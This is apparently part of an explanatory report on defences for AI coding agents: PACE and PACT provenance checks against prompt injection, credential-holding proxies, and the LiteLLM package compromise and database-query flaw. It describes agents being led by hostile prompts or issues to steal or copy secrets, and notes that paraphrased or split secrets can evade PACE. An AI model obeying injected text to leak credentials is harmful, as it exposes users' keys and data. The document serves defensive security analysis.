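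PACE's effect on task scores is less certain than it appears from the table. Across the full benchmarks, PACE lowered scores by less than three points. But on a smaller set of AgentDyn tasks with another model, Qwen 3.8 27B, it halved the score, from 66.7% to 33.3%. When Li and colleagues used only the part that blocks paths from untrusted text, the score on that set fell to zero. They also let an attacker adapt to the defence over up to 50 attempts per case. The attacker succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without PACE and in none with it, though zero successes in 30 cases is consistent with a true success rate as high as 11%.

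The mathematical guarantees in *PACE* also cover a stricter version than the one tested here. The tested version completes more tasks because it can restore a call that one of its checks has blocked.

Much of the remaining difficulty is working out where a value came from. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) tests PACT, which judges each argument of a tool call separately. In diagnostic tests that supplied the true source of every value, PACT stopped all attacks and completed all the tasks. With the strongest models on AgentDojo, where PACT had to infer the sources, it still stopped every attack but completed fewer tasks.

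These systems would be hard to build into a credential-injecting proxy alone. They check tool calls, where the software running the agent has access to the user's request and what the agent has read. The proxy receives only a web request. But when a coding agent writes and runs a script, the tool call shows the command that starts the script and not necessarily the requests it will send. Those requests first appear at the proxy. A good design would probably need to check both tool calls and web requests, with the agent's software sending the proxy a list of the repositories the user's request covers.

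Even perfect records of sources have limits. In Anthropic's exercise, the employee typed the hostile prompt, so a system that trusts the user would have treated the theft as authorised. If the developer asks the agent to copy text from `plans` to `game`, a hostile issue may still influence which text it copies. PACE looks for copies of protected text, but it can miss a secret that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces.

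### The cost of keeping many keys in one place

Most of these limits work better if all requests go through one proxy, but that proxy then holds many keys. Attackers compromised one such gateway, LiteLLM, in March 2026.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that attackers published two malicious versions of its package, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on 24 March. The code searched machines for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent them to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) say they think the attackers got in because LiteLLM's build system ran a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner, in an environment that also held the passwords for publishing new releases. LiteLLM has since begun replacing those passwords with short-lived credentials.

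The primary reports differ on how long the attack lasted. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the site that distributed them, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure seems more likely, because that many downloads in 40 minutes would be about 3,000 a minute, and the package normally gets around 1,700. Neither report confirms the estimate of 500,000 affected identities that Hartman cites.

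The March attack is only partial evidence about gateways. The malicious code stole whatever it found on any machine that installed the package. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because that image used fixed versions of its components.

A second flaw, a month later, is a clearer case. LiteLLM checks a key from each caller before it forwards a request. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), that check inserted the key directly into a database query, so a caller without a valid key could send database commands in its place. OSV lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10. Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-42208* reports that the security firm Sysdig saw the first attempt to exploit the flaw about 36 hours after disclosure. The attacker directly targeted the tables that held callers' keys, the stored provider credentials and the gateway's configuration.

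In this case, the flaw that could let attackers in was in the code that checked callers. In March, Dholakia and Jaff had written that their investigation had so far found no way to attack the proxy without logging in, but the released code already contained the flaw. Dholakia and Jaffer advise customers in *Security Update* to upgrade to version 1.83.10.

If a thief copies a key from a gateway, only the limits that the service itself enforces still apply, such as a token's scope and expiry date. This is a strong reason to give a proxy narrow credentials even if its own rules are strict. Operators should also check how the gateway stores credentials. Permit's gateway writes them to its database unencrypted unless the operator turns on a separate encryption service, which Permit tells operators to do before storing production keys.

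A local proxy like fnox keeps fewer secrets in one place because it loads only those that one session's rules need. But a company with hundreds of developers would then have to keep hundreds of rule files correct, and would have no single place to cut off a misbehaving agent.
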